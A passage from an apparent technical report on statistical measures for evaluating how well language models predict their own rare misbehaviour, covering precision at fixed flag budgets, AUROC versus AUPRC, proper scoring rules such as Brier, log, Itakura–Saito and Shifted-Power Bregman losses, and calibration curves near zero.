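The usual correction is to measure *H* and *F* on the enriched set and put the deployment base rate into Bayes' rule. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, checked this correction on financial data, where they could look up the true answers. Their detector searched the price of stock index futures for sudden moves caused by economic announcements. They ran it on three sets of dates, in which 100%, 82% and 10.5% of the candidates were real announcements, and its precision was 100%, 91% and 18.3%, respectively.

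Averaging the first two figures would have given a prediction of 95.5% for the third set. Bayes' rule gave 17.7%, but Huang and colleagues used the hit rate from the third set itself, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. With the 90% hit rate from the first set, Bayes' rule gives about 23%, which is still much closer to the actual figure than 95.5%. The false alarm rate came from a separate analysis of the detector. It couldn't have been measured on the first set, which had no negatives.

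The correction assumes that the safe inputs in the test resemble those in deployment. Abbasi and colleagues kept the attack rate at 2% and varied only the share of hard negatives, the safe cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. The precision of the detector that had scored 7.6% then ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. Self-prediction probably has the same problem, since Gondil found that models' ability to separate requests they would refuse from those they would answer, measured by d′, fell by 40% to 75% near the boundary between the two.

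The positives must be representative too, and an experimenter can easily break this condition when misbehaviour is random. Suppose the test set contains 100 inputs from each group of the example set, each run once. Flagging groups B and C then gives a hit rate of 99.7% and a false alarm rate of 62.7%. With these rates and the correct base rate of 0.57%, Bayes' rule gives a precision of 0.9%, about a fifth of the true 4.8%. The estimate is wrong because choosing inputs by group changed the mix of both the positives and the negatives.

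The remedy in this case is to weight each input by the number of deployment inputs it represents, which is 90 for group A, 9 for group B and 1 for group C. The flagged inputs then have a total weight of 1,000 and contain 48 expected misbehaviours, which gives the correct precision of 4.8%. This requires recording how likely each input was to enter the test set, which is easy when sampling from a log but impossible for inputs that somebody wrote for the test.

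No weighting helps if the test lacks the kind of inputs found in deployment. When Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one benchmark and tested them on another, none ranked cases better than chance. One of the designs had reached an AUROC of 0.996 when trained and tested on the second benchmark.

### A fixed budget of flags

A developer who can check only 100 inputs can have the predictor rank all the inputs and then check the top 100, without choosing a threshold in advance. The share of positives among those 100 is the *precision at 100 flags*. If inputs tie for the last places, the score is the average over random tie-breaks. The table uses single-sample labels.

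| Predictor | Flags | Expected hits | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100 | 30 | 30% | 53% |
| Peer | 100 | 4.8 | 4.8% | 8% |
| Denier | 100 | 0.57 | 0.57% | 1% |
| Exact or peer | 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% | 84% |

With 100 flags, the exact predictor finds six times as much misbehaviour as the peer, because the peer's flags fall at random among the 1,000 inputs in groups B and C. With 1,000 flags, they find the same amount, because both flag all of groups B and C. The alarmist would match the exact predictor in both cases, because the amount found depends only on how a predictor ranks the inputs.

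The budget has to grow with the number of inputs for results to be comparable. In a log of 100,000 inputs with the same mix, 100 flags would still give the exact predictor a precision of 30%, but its recall would fall to 5%. One convention is to flag as many cases as there are positives, which makes precision and recall equal. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying rare cases, does this for credit card fraud by flagging the 0.17% of transactions with the highest scores. The example set has 57 positives, so with 57 flags the exact predictor would have a precision and recall of 30%.

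### False alarms on dangerous inputs

With 100 flags, the highest expected precision is 30%, even for a predictor with access to every input's misbehaviour rate. The expected number of hits is the sum of the flagged inputs' misbehaviour rates, so expected precision can't exceed the average rate of the 100 most dangerous inputs. Each of those inputs leads to misbehaviour on 30% of runs and harmless output on the other 70%.

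The exact predictor's 70 false alarms are therefore all on inputs it correctly flagged as dangerous. If the developer ran each of those inputs nine more times, about 67 of them would produce misbehaviour at least once. The peer has about 95 false alarms, mostly on inputs from group B, and nine more runs of each would produce misbehaviour on only about 21.

Precision changes if dangerous inputs, instead of bad runs, count as positives. In the next table, each predictor gets 100 flags under the four labels from earlier sections.

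| Label | Exact: precision | Exact: recall | Peer: precision | Peer: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sample | 30% | 53% | 4.8% | 8% |
| Any-in-100 | 100% | 6% | 88% | 5% |
| Rate above 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Rate above 1% | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% |

If the aim is to find inputs on which the model routinely fails, the 10% threshold is the right label, and the exact predictor scores perfectly. The single-sample precision of 30% is more useful for estimating how many bad outputs a filter would stop, because most of the outputs it blocked would have been harmless.

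The 1% threshold gives 1,000 positives, so recall with 100 flags cannot exceed 10%. An experimenter should therefore report the best achievable precision and recall beside the observed ones. When each label comes from a single sample, the experimenter has to estimate the best precision from fresh runs on the 100 inputs with the highest measured rates.

### The area under the precision-recall curve

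The *precision-recall curve* plots precision against recall for every possible threshold. The area under it, AUPRC, summarises a predictor without fixing a budget. A common way to calculate it, called *average precision*, multiplies the precision at each threshold by the recall gained there and adds up the results. For the exact predictor with single-sample labels, this gives

0.526 × 0.30 + 0.316 × 0.048 + 0.158 × 0.0057 = 0.174.

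The peer's AUPRC is 0.041. The denier's is 0.0057, which is the base rate and also the expected score of random guessing. The exact predictor's AUPRC is four times the peer's, whereas their AUROCs differ by only 0.022.

The method of calculating AUPRC matters when many inputs have the same score, as they will if a model answers in whole percentages. Saito and Rehmsmeier advise against joining points on the curve with straight lines, because precision does not change in a straight line between them (*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, 2015). Straight lines would raise the exact predictor's AUPRC from 0.174 to 0.217, while the correct curve between the points gives 0.189.

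Saito and Rehmsmeier mainly argue that people misread ROC plots when positives are rare. Their example has two sets of 20 cases, one with 10 positives and the other with 5. A classifier has a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 40% on both sets, so its position on the ROC plot is the same, but its precision falls from 60% on the first set to 33% on the second.

Many researchers have drawn the broader conclusion that AUPRC is a better score than AUROC whenever positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this is false. They write both scores as averages over the positives. If *t* is the score of a randomly chosen positive, *F*(*t*) is the share of negatives that score above it and *R*(*t*) is the share of all cases that do, then

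AUROC = 1 − E[*F*(*t*)],

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) E[*F*(*t*)/*R*(*t*)].

The important difference is the division by *R*(*t*), which makes a false alarm count for more near the top of the ranking, where few cases score above *t*.

Suppose a predictor ranks 1,000 inputs, and the only two positives are 2nd and 501st. Moving the first positive up one place, past a negative, raises average precision from 0.252 to 0.502. Moving the second up one place raises it by only 0.000004. Either change raises AUROC by 0.0005. McDermott and colleagues prove that swapping any two neighbouring cases that are in the wrong order improves AUROC by the same amount, but improves AUPRC more the higher the pair is in the ranking. Whether that is desirable depends on how the developer will use the ranking, not on rarity alone.

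They also show that AUPRC can favour one group of cases over another. They simulated two groups, with 5% of cases positive in the first and 1% in the second. Repeatedly choosing the changes that most improved overall AUPRC helped mainly the first group. In the more realistic version of the simulation, AUROC within the second group fell. Choosing changes by overall AUROC improved both groups. The evidence from four real datasets was weaker, with mixed results where the groups had similar base rates. In self-prediction, if misbehaviour is more common in coding tasks than in conversations, a developer who uses AUPRC to choose how to word the question may get better warnings about code and worse ones about conversations.

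McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that made the broad claim for AUPRC. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024), Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues trace the claim to a passing remark in an earlier paper by Davis and Goadrich. In their simulations, a classifier's AUROC stayed the same as positives became rarer, while its AUPRC fell sharply. Subtracting the base rate from AUPRC, or dividing AUPRC by it, did not remove this dependence. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) also says that AUROC does not overestimate performance, and that AUPRC is usually lower because it measures something else.

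No direct rebuttal of McDermott and colleagues' theorems seems to have appeared, but the older advice still does. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing scores, says the precision-recall curve is often more informative when positives are rare, and *VAE-Inf* cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the same view of AUPRC. Abbasi and colleagues report AUROC alongside a version of average precision that recalculates precision at every threshold for a chosen base rate. Their method is compatible with Richardson and colleagues' finding because it calculates precision from the hit and false alarm rates instead of adjusting the final area under the curve.

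Precision and recall at 1,000 flags directly measure what matters to a developer who will rerun the top 1,000 logged inputs. AUPRC is reasonable when the number of reruns will be small but is undecided, or when false alarms are much worse than misses. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when misses are worse, because the threshold will then be low and low-scoring positives matter most. They also recommend it for comparing predictors with no particular use in mind, which covers most research on whether models can predict their own behaviour.

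Much of the area that AUROC measures comes from thresholds that produce too many flags for anyone to check. Richardson and colleagues suggest using only the part of the ROC curve with a false alarm rate below, say, 10%, and rescaling the area so that guessing still scores 0.5. On the example set, this gives the exact predictor 0.82 and the peer 0.70, a much larger gap than in the full AUROC. The score still doesn't depend on the base rate. According to the medical guidance, a drawback is that a partial area loses AUROC's simple interpretation as the chance of ranking a random pair correctly.

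### Precision from a few dozen positives

If 30 of 100 flagged inputs lead to misbehaviour, the exact 95% interval for precision is 21% to 40%. If 57 inputs in the whole test lead to misbehaviour, the interval for recall is wider, at 39% to 66%. A test a tenth the size would have about 6 such inputs, and 3 correct flags out of 10 would give an interval for precision of 7% to 65%.

Reweighting results from an enriched test to a lower base rate magnifies their uncertainty. Suppose an experimenter tests the predictor with a 90% hit rate on 100 positives and 100 negatives and observes 5 false alarms. Precision on the test set is 94.7%, with an interval of 88% to 98%. But the false alarm rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 11.3%, so precision at a base rate of 1% could be between 7% and 36%, even if the hit rate is exactly 90%. Testing on more negatives would narrow this range.

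A perfect precision score can be especially misleading. If a predictor with GPT-5.4's hit rate of 69% raised no false alarms on 500 harmless cases, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three. At a base rate of 0.57%, its precision could then be as low as 40%. A *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test cases, would not show this because every resample would also contain no false alarms. Its interval for precision would run from 100% to 100%.

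An experimenter can make the precision estimate more certain with less compute by rerunning only the flagged inputs. This works because single-sample precision for a fixed set of flagged inputs is their average misbehaviour rate. Running each of the exact predictor's 100 flagged inputs ten times would cut the standard error from 4.6 percentage points to 1.4. Measuring recall takes more compute, because the other 27 expected misbehaviours are spread over the 9,900 unflagged inputs.

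## Brier scores and other losses for small probabilities

A developer who wants to forecast incidents, or to decide whether an input is safe enough to process, needs accurate rates. AUROC and precision at a fixed budget test only the ranking, so the alarmist scores as well as the exact predictor. A *loss* compares the stated probability with what happened, and lower is better. The most common loss for probabilities is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1.

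### Proper scoring rules

Some losses reward a forecaster for stating something other than its real estimate. Suppose the loss is the absolute difference between the stated probability *s* and the outcome *y*. If the model misbehaves with probability *p*, the expected loss is

*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*s* = *p* + *s*(1 − 2*p*).

Whenever *p* is below 50%, this is smallest at *s* = 0. A model with accurate information about every rate in the example set would therefore get its best score by reporting 0 every time. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field, lists a linear score of this kind among the flawed rules that people still commonly use.

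A *proper scoring rule* removes the incentive. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) explain in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, a rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected loss by stating what they believe. It is *strictly* proper if every other answer has a higher expected loss. For the Brier score, the expected loss on one input is

*p*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *p*)*s*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*s* − *p*)².

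The first term on the right does not depend on the answer, and the second is zero only when *s* = *p*, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

Plain accuracy, which rounds each forecast to "yes" or "no" and counts the errors, is proper but not strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that such a score depends only on which side of the threshold a forecast falls. No rate in the example set reaches 50%, so the exact predictor's and the denier's forecasts all round to "no", and both make 57 errors on average, an accuracy of 99.43%.

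The Brier score is proper, which gives human forecasters an incentive to report honest probabilities. This incentive matters less for a language model unless the model is trained on the score. Properness is still useful because it guarantees that no predictor can score better on average than one that reports the exact probabilities.

### Outcome noise and error

Averaging the last formula over all inputs splits the expected Brier score into two parts:

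mean of *p*(*x*)(1 − *p*(*x*)) + mean of (*s*(*x*) − *p*(*x*))².

The first part is the noise in the outcomes, which no predictor can avoid. The second is the mean squared error of the stated rates. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the same split for proper scoring rules in general, calling the first part *entropy* and the second *divergence*.

With one run per input, an experimenter sees only the sum. A second run makes it possible to separate the parts. Two runs on the same input disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so half the share of inputs with disagreeing runs is an estimate of the noise. On the example set, about 95 of the 10,000 inputs would give one run of each kind, which puts the noise at 0.0048. With *n* runs and a measured rate *p̂*, an unbiased estimate of the squared error on an input is

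(*s* − *p̂*)² − *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/(*n* − 1).

Without the subtraction, the formula would count sampling error in the measured rate against the predictor. With ten runs per input, the exact predictor would appear to have a mean squared error of 0.0005, about half the denier's real error.

### Constant denial scores well

The *Brier skill score* is the proportional reduction in Brier score compared with always stating the base rate. On the example set, always stating 0.57% gives a Brier score of 0.00567.

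| Predictor | Outcome noise | Mean squared error | Expected Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.0048 | 0 | 0.0048 | 0.16 |
| Peer | 0.0048 | 0.0007 | 0.0055 | 0.035 |
| Denier | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.0057 | −0.006 |
| Alarmist | 0.0048 | 0.0128 | 0.0176 | −2.1 |

A model that always denies it will misbehave has a Brier score equal to the base rate, because it loses 1 point for each misbehaviour and nothing otherwise. Noise accounts for 84% of that score, so even a model that knew the rates exactly would score only about a sixth better. Someone who saw the two Brier scores without a baseline could easily conclude that the model that denies everything knows itself almost perfectly.

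The alarmist ranks the inputs perfectly but has the worst score, three times the denier's. More than half of its error comes from group B, where it predicts 30% instead of 2%. An experimenter could remove all of this error by calibrating the alarmist, which means replacing each of its three predictions with the frequency of misbehaviour observed among the inputs that received that prediction.

The gap between the exact predictor and the denier is 0.0009. In a single pass over all 10,000 inputs, the measured gap has a standard deviation of about 0.0003, so the experiment would usually detect the difference. With 1,000 inputs, the standard deviation is about 0.0009, as large as the gap.

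The maximum skill score for this set is only 0.16, even for a predictor that gives the true rate for every input. This is the square of the noise ceiling on correlation with one run per input. The peer's score of 0.035 is 22% of that maximum. An experimenter with repeated runs can get this percentage directly by measuring the predictor's mean squared error against the true rates, which leaves out the noise, and comparing it with the variance of those rates.

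The maximum skill score falls as misbehaviour becomes rarer. If every rate in the example set were a tenth as high, the exact predictor's skill score would be 0.016 instead of 0.16, even though its AUROC would hardly change. Its Brier score would improve from 0.0048 to 0.0006, and the denier's would improve too. Judged by Brier score, a denier tested on the safer model would seem to have far better self-knowledge than an exact predictor tested on the original one. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* therefore advises researchers to compare Brier scores only on the same population, and against a forecaster that always states the base rate.

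*Forecasting* also classifies the skill score as improper. One reason is that the base rate in the denominator usually comes from the same outcomes as the numerator, so passes with few misbehaviours get more weight. A forecaster could exploit this by stating rates that are slightly too low. On the example set, the best adjustment is only about 2% of each rate. The skill score always ranks predictors tested on the same outcomes in the same order as the Brier score.

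### A tenfold error on the safest inputs

Suppose the exact predictor states 0.01% for group A instead of 0.1%. Its forecast for those 9,000 inputs falls from 9 misbehaviours to about 1, but its Brier score rises by only

0.9 × (0.001 − 0.0001)² = 0.0000007.

Understating group C's rate by the same factor gives a loss of 0.0007, a thousand times as large, although it misses only about three times as many misbehaviours. Squared error also penalises overstating a rate far more than understating it by the same factor. Overstating group A's rate tenfold, at 1%, gives 100 times the loss of understating it tenfold.

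This is reasonable if a developer cares about a handful of dangerous inputs. It is a poor fit for a model that will process a billion inputs like those in group A, because the two stated rates then imply a million and a hundred thousand incidents. There, the loss should depend on the ratio between the stated rate and the true one. Several proper losses do, and they can reverse the ranking of predictors. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the experimenter has to choose a rule that suits the application.

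### Log loss and the stated zero

*Log loss* is −ln *s* if the model misbehaves and −ln(1 − *s*) if it does not. It is also strictly proper. On the example set, the exact predictor's expected log loss is 0.022. Understating the probabilities in group A tenfold adds 0.0013, or about 6%, and understating those in group C tenfold adds 0.0046. Under log loss, the second error therefore adds less than four times as much as the first.

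The peer does better relative to the base rate under log loss than under the Brier score. Its log loss is 0.026, and always stating the base rate gives 0.035, so the peer achieves 67% of the possible improvement, compared with 22% under the Brier score. The peer's main achievement is recognising that group A is very safe, which log loss rewards more.

The denier's log loss is infinite because a single misbehaviour on an input with a stated rate of 0 adds a loss of −ln 0. Of the common scoring rules that *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) lists, only the logarithmic one has an unbounded penalty. That penalty makes sense if a forecast of 0 means that misbehaviour is impossible. But if the exact predictor had to answer in whole percentages, it would round 0.1% to 0 and also have an infinite loss.

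Experimenters usually avoid the problem by replacing 0 with a small positive number, and the choice of number can determine which predictor scores better. If 0 is replaced with one in a million, the denier's log loss is 0.079, better than the alarmist's 0.099. If it is replaced with one in a billion, the denier's loss rises to 0.118, worse than the alarmist's. For answers in whole percentages, a defensible replacement is 0.25%, the middle of the range that rounds to 0. The exact predictor with rounded answers then scores 0.023, nearly as good as without rounding, and the denier scores 0.037, slightly worse than always stating the base rate.

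### The Itakura–Saito loss

Wu and Hilton wanted to score estimates of probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 without letting the largest ones dominate. They used the *Itakura–Saito loss*,

*D*(*p*, *s*) = *p*/*s* − ln(*p*/*s*) − 1,

which depends only on the ratio of the true rate to the stated one. A tenfold understatement costs 6.7 and a tenfold overstatement 1.4, whether the true rate is 30% or one in a billion. The loss is a proper scoring rule, and it penalises understatement more, which suits a safety test.

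The loss has no finite value when the stated rate is zero, and many of Wu and Hilton's estimation methods often returned zero. They therefore fitted a transformation, *s* → *as<sup>c</sup>* + *b*, to each method's estimates, choosing *a*, *b* and *c* to minimise the loss. This requires the true probabilities, which would not be available when anyone needs the estimates.

The same repair would defeat the purpose of a test of self-prediction. It would turn the denier's zeros into the best constant, 0.57%, which would credit the denier with knowing the base rate. The alarmist would do even better, because the transformation has three adjustable numbers and the alarmist gives only three different answers. The fit could convert those answers into the exact rates and reduce the alarmist's loss to zero.

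When self-predictions are scored with the Itakura–Saito loss, a measured rate of zero makes the loss infinite, whatever rate the model stated. An experimenter can avoid this by dropping the terms that do not depend on the stated rate, which leaves *p̂*/*s* + ln *s*. Differences between predictors' scores are then finite, provided that no predictor states a rate of zero. They can still be very noisy, because each misbehaviour on an input with a stated rate of 0.1% adds 1,000 to the total.

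### The Shifted-Power Bregman loss

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the experimenter choose how heavily to penalise understatement. With *p* for the true rate and *s* for the stated one, their *Shifted-Power Bregman loss* is

*B*(*p*, *s*) = ∫<sub>*p*</sub><sup>*s*</sup> (*t* − *p*)(*t* + *ε*)<sup>−*α*</sup> d*t*.

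The integral adds up a penalty at every probability *t* between the true rate and the stated one. Each penalty is the distance from *t* to the true rate, multiplied by the weight (*t* + *ε*)<sup>−*α*</sup>. Because this weight is largest near zero, the integral covers larger weights when the stated rate is too low than when it is too high by the same factor. The small positive shift *ε* keeps the weight finite at *t* = 0.

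The exponent *α* controls the balance between the penalties for understatement and overstatement. Without the shift, the penalty for a tenfold understatement compares with that for a tenfold overstatement as follows.

| *α* | Corresponding loss | Understatement cost ÷ overstatement cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Squared error (halved) | 0.01 |
| 1 | Close to log loss when probabilities are small | 0.2 |
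| 1.5 | | 1 |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito | 4.8 |
| 3 | | 100 |

Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by *p*<sup>*α*−2−*γ*</sup> before averaging over inputs. With *γ* = 0, an error by a given factor counts about equally at every true rate. A positive *γ* gives rarer events more weight. With *γ* = 1, for example, the same error counts ten times as much for an event that is ten times as rare. They suggest *α* = 1.5 and *γ* = 0 for neutral comparisons of methods, and *α* between 3 and 6 with *γ* between 1 and 2 for audits of catastrophic risk.

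Their rule of thumb is to set *ε* to a hundredth of the smallest true rate, divided by the largest factor of error the experimenter wants to cover. On the example set, with errors up to a factor of 100, this gives one in ten million. The next table uses that value with *α* = 1.5 and *γ* = 0.

| Predictor | Log loss | Itakura–Saito | Shifted-Power Bregman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.022 | 0 | 0 |
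| Peer | 0.026 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Alarmist | 0.099 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| Denier | infinite | infinite | 291 |

The denier ranks last under all three losses, but just behind the peer under the Brier score. Its loss of 291 is mostly due to the choice of *ε*, though. Making *ε* 100 times larger reduces it to 26, and with *ε* at one in 10,000 the denier would rank above the alarmist. Parulekar and Liu report that the rankings in their experiments were stable as *ε* varied over four orders of magnitude. An experimenter testing a model that often answers 0 should also check whether the rankings change with *ε*.

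The weight on each input is a further problem because it depends on the true rate, which the experimenter can only estimate. If the experimenter used the measured rate instead, with *α* = 1.5 and *γ* = 0, an input with no misbehaviour in its runs would get infinite weight. Even with finite weights, taking the weight and the outcome from the same runs would favour predictors that state rates below the true ones, because inputs whose runs happened to show little misbehaviour would count for more. Setting *α* = 2 and *γ* = 0 avoids both problems by giving all inputs equal weight.

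### The better estimator depends on the penalty

Parulekar and Liu estimate the probability that a particular token will be a model's top choice when the input consists of random tokens. They use Wu and Hilton's benchmark and models with only one, two or four layers. Their experiments do not involve self-prediction, but the results show how much the choice of loss matters when probabilities are small.

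Parulekar and Liu compared two methods that work on a model's internal activations. Wu and Hilton's method, QLD, splits the activations into two parts and recombines them as if the parts were independent, which tends to overestimate the smallest probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's method, GA-AMLS, breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. Its estimates are closer to the truth on average than QLD's, but they vary more.

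With *α* = 1.5, GA-AMLS had the lower loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With *α* = 2, QLD did better because it overestimated, which avoided the heavier penalty for underestimates. The older measures disagreed in the same way. GA-AMLS had the lower squared error in the logarithm of the probability, which penalises overestimates and underestimates equally but is not proper, and QLD had the lower Itakura–Saito loss.

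The average losses also obscured large differences between types of input. In the two-layer model with *α* = 1.5, GA-AMLS's loss was about four times QLD's on hexadecimal strings, but less than a third of QLD's on strings of programming names. The reference probabilities were uncertain too. If an event has a probability of one in a billion, the benchmark's 4.3 billion samples contain only about four hits, so the estimate has a relative standard error of 48%. Raising *γ* puts the most weight on these rare events.

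The ranking can similarly reverse when a model's predictions of its own behaviour are compared with another model's predictions of it. If one model tends to understate rates and the other to overstate them, the experimenter's choice of *α* may determine which appears more accurate. The experimenter should therefore choose *α* before seeing the results, based on how serious each kind of error would be in the intended use.

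### Averaging over decision thresholds

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) relates proper scores directly to such costs. Suppose a developer can check an input at a cost of *c*, measured as a fraction of the harm from letting misbehaviour through. Checking is worthwhile if the probability of misbehaviour is above *c*, so *c* is the best threshold for acting on an accurate forecast. A needless check wastes *c*, and a missed misbehaviour costs 1 − *c* more than checking would have. The *regret* at *c* is the average of these costs over all inputs.

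The Brier score equals twice the average regret when the threshold *c* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. (The theorem in the paper's main text omits the factor of two, which appears in the appendix proof and does not affect rankings.) Log loss averages the same regret but weights each threshold by 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1.

Flores and colleagues use this result to argue for proper scores over measures tied to one threshold or a fixed number of flags. Accuracy is appropriate when *c* is ½, meaning a false alarm is as bad as a miss. Precision among the top *K* cases is appropriate when a fixed limit on flags makes the decisions depend on each other, and AUROC when there is such a limit but its size is unknown. They think most real decisions are made case by case and the right threshold is uncertain. They used a language model to survey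 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on binary classifiers reported accuracy, while fewer than 15% reported a Brier score.

By this reasoning, precision at a fixed budget suits choosing which logged inputs to rerun, but a developer whose filter handles requests as they arrive should use a proper score. The cost model suits reruns better than blocking, because it assigns the same cost to acting on an input whether or not the input is dangerous, while blocking does damage mainly when the request is harmless.

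### The clipped Brier score

Thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1 are a strange choice for rare misbehaviour, because half of them describe a developer who would check an input only if it was more likely than not to cause harm. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, made a similar objection in medicine. In their example, 20% of cancer patients have a tumour that has spread to the lymph nodes. Missing the spread is far worse than removing the nodes needlessly, so it is sensible to treat everybody rather than nobody. But assuming that every patient is positive gets a worse Brier score (0.80) than assuming that every patient is negative (0.20). A model that underestimated risk also scored better (0.154) than one that overestimated it (0.171).

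Assel and colleagues recommend *net benefit*, the share of patients treated correctly minus *c*/(1 − *c*) times the share treated needlessly, where *c* is the threshold. At a threshold of 5%, treating everybody has a net benefit of 0.158 and treating nobody has a net benefit of 0.

Flores and colleagues accept that the ordinary Brier score covers irrelevant thresholds, but they reply that the remedy is to average over the relevant ones. Their *clipped Brier score* takes a range from *a* to *b* and moves any stated rate outside it to the nearer end. It then subtracts the score that a perfect forecast of the outcomes would get after the same clipping, and divides by the width of the range:

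[mean of (*y* − clip(*s*))² − mean of (*y* − clip(*y*))²]/(*b* − *a*).

In their recalculation of the cancer example with thresholds from 5% to 20%, treating everybody scores 0.20 and treating nobody scores 0.35, so the order reverses. The ranking of all eight strategies closely follows net benefit at 5%, except for treating everybody, because it has no net benefit at 20%. The rest of the table is less convincing. Its "well calibrated" model has an ordinary Brier score of 0.17, whereas Assel and colleagues report 0.139, and it scores worse than the version that underestimates risk. A proper score should not rank a truly well calibrated model below that version, so the simulation probably differs from the original. This doesn't affect the comparison between treating everybody and treating nobody, which doesn't depend on the model.

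Flores and colleagues also tested the clipped score on real breast cancer data. Guidelines disagree on whether to offer preventive treatment from a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. A model tuned to a threshold of 2% had a much worse ordinary Brier score than the alternatives (0.0415 against 0.0263), but it had the best clipped score over the range from 1.66% to 3% (0.00055 against 0.00066).

On the example set, the choice of range has an even larger effect.

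| Predictor | All thresholds | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.5% to 5% | 5% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.0048 | 0.0011 | 0.0052 | 0.0069 |
| Peer | 0.0055 | 0.0011 | 0.0070 | 0.0094 |
| Denier | 0.0057 | 0.0114 | 0.0111 | 0.0094 |
| Alarmist | 0.0176 | 0.0011 | 0.0547 | 0.0348 |

In the lowest range, a missed misbehaviour is at least 1,000 times as bad as a needless check, so the right policy is to check everything. The alarmist's forecasts lead to that policy, so the alarmist ties with the exact predictor, while the denier's loss is ten times as high. From 0.5% to 5%, the denier's loss is about twice the exact predictor's, and the alarmist is again the worst. From 5% to 30%, the peer ties with the denier because none of the peer's stated rates reaches 5%, so its forecasts would never lead to a check.

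These ties occur because the clipped score is proper but not strictly proper. It does not penalise errors that would not change a decision within the chosen range. This helps a developer who knows roughly how much effort a check takes and how much harm a miss would do. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can state its own misbehaviour rates needs a strictly proper score, because a clipped one can give the best possible score to a predictor whose probabilities are wrong by a factor of 50.

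## Calibration curves near zero

The Brier score shows that the alarmist's probabilities are wrong. A *calibration curve*, or reliability diagram, also shows where they are wrong and in which direction. To draw one, the experimenter groups inputs by stated probability and plots how often the model misbehaved in each group against that probability. If the frequencies match the stated probabilities, the points lie on the diagonal and the predictor is *calibrated*. Points below the diagonal mean that the predictor overstated the risk.

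Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, define a predictor *s* as calibrated if, for every probability *r* that it states,

P(*y* = 1 | *s*(*x*) = *r*) = *r*.

Calibration applies to groups of inputs, not single ones. The peer predicts 4.8% for all 1,000 inputs in groups B and C, and it is calibrated because 4.8% of runs on them lead to misbehaviour. But all 1,000 predictions are wrong, because each input's true rate is either 2% or 30%.

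### Expected calibration error

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the curve to the diagonal, weighted by the number of inputs in each group:

ECE = Σ<sub>*b*</sub> (*n<sub>b</sub>*/*N*) |*ȳ<sub>b</sub>* − *s̄<sub>b</sub>*|.

Here *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of inputs in group *b*, *ȳ<sub>b</sub>* is the observed frequency of misbehaviour and *s̄<sub>b</sub>* is the average stated probability. With one group for each probability that the alarmist states, its ECE on the example set is

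0.9 × 0.049 + 0.09 × 0.28 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.075.

The table sets ECE beside AUROC and *resolution*, the weighted mean squared distance between the groups' observed frequencies and the base rate.

| Predictor | ECE | Resolution | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.895 |
| Peer | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.873 |
| Denier | 0.006 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Alarmist | 0.075 | 0.0009 | 0.895 |
| Always the base rate | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

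A predictor can therefore have a low ECE without recognising any of the inputs on which the model is more likely to misbehave. One that states the base rate, 0.57%, for every input has a perfect ECE, and the denier's is close to perfect because the base rate is so low. Manokhin (2026), in *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, compared 21 predictors on 30 ordinary classification tasks. The predictor that always stated the base rate had the best average rank on a statistical test of calibration and the worst on AUROC.

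Resolution comes from a standard way of splitting the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + π(1 − π),

where π is the base rate and reliability is the ECE formula with squared distances in place of absolute ones. The alarmist has the same resolution as the exact predictor, so its poor Brier score is entirely due to reliability.

### Bins and axes near zero

When a predictor states many different probabilities, too few inputs share each one, so the experimenter has to group similar probabilities into *bins*. Cruz and colleagues used ten bins of equal width, which is a common choice. On the example set, the bin from 0% to 10% holds 9,900 of the exact predictor's answers and all of the peer's, so the peer's curve is a single point.

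*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. Suppose a predictor states 0.3% for group A, 0% for group B and 30% for group C. It rates group B as the safest, although misbehaviour is 20 times as frequent there as in group A. With ten equal-width bins, A and B share a bin, and the average prediction for that bin is 0.27%, which matches the observed frequency, so the ECE is 0. With a separate bin for each stated probability, the ECE is 0.0036.

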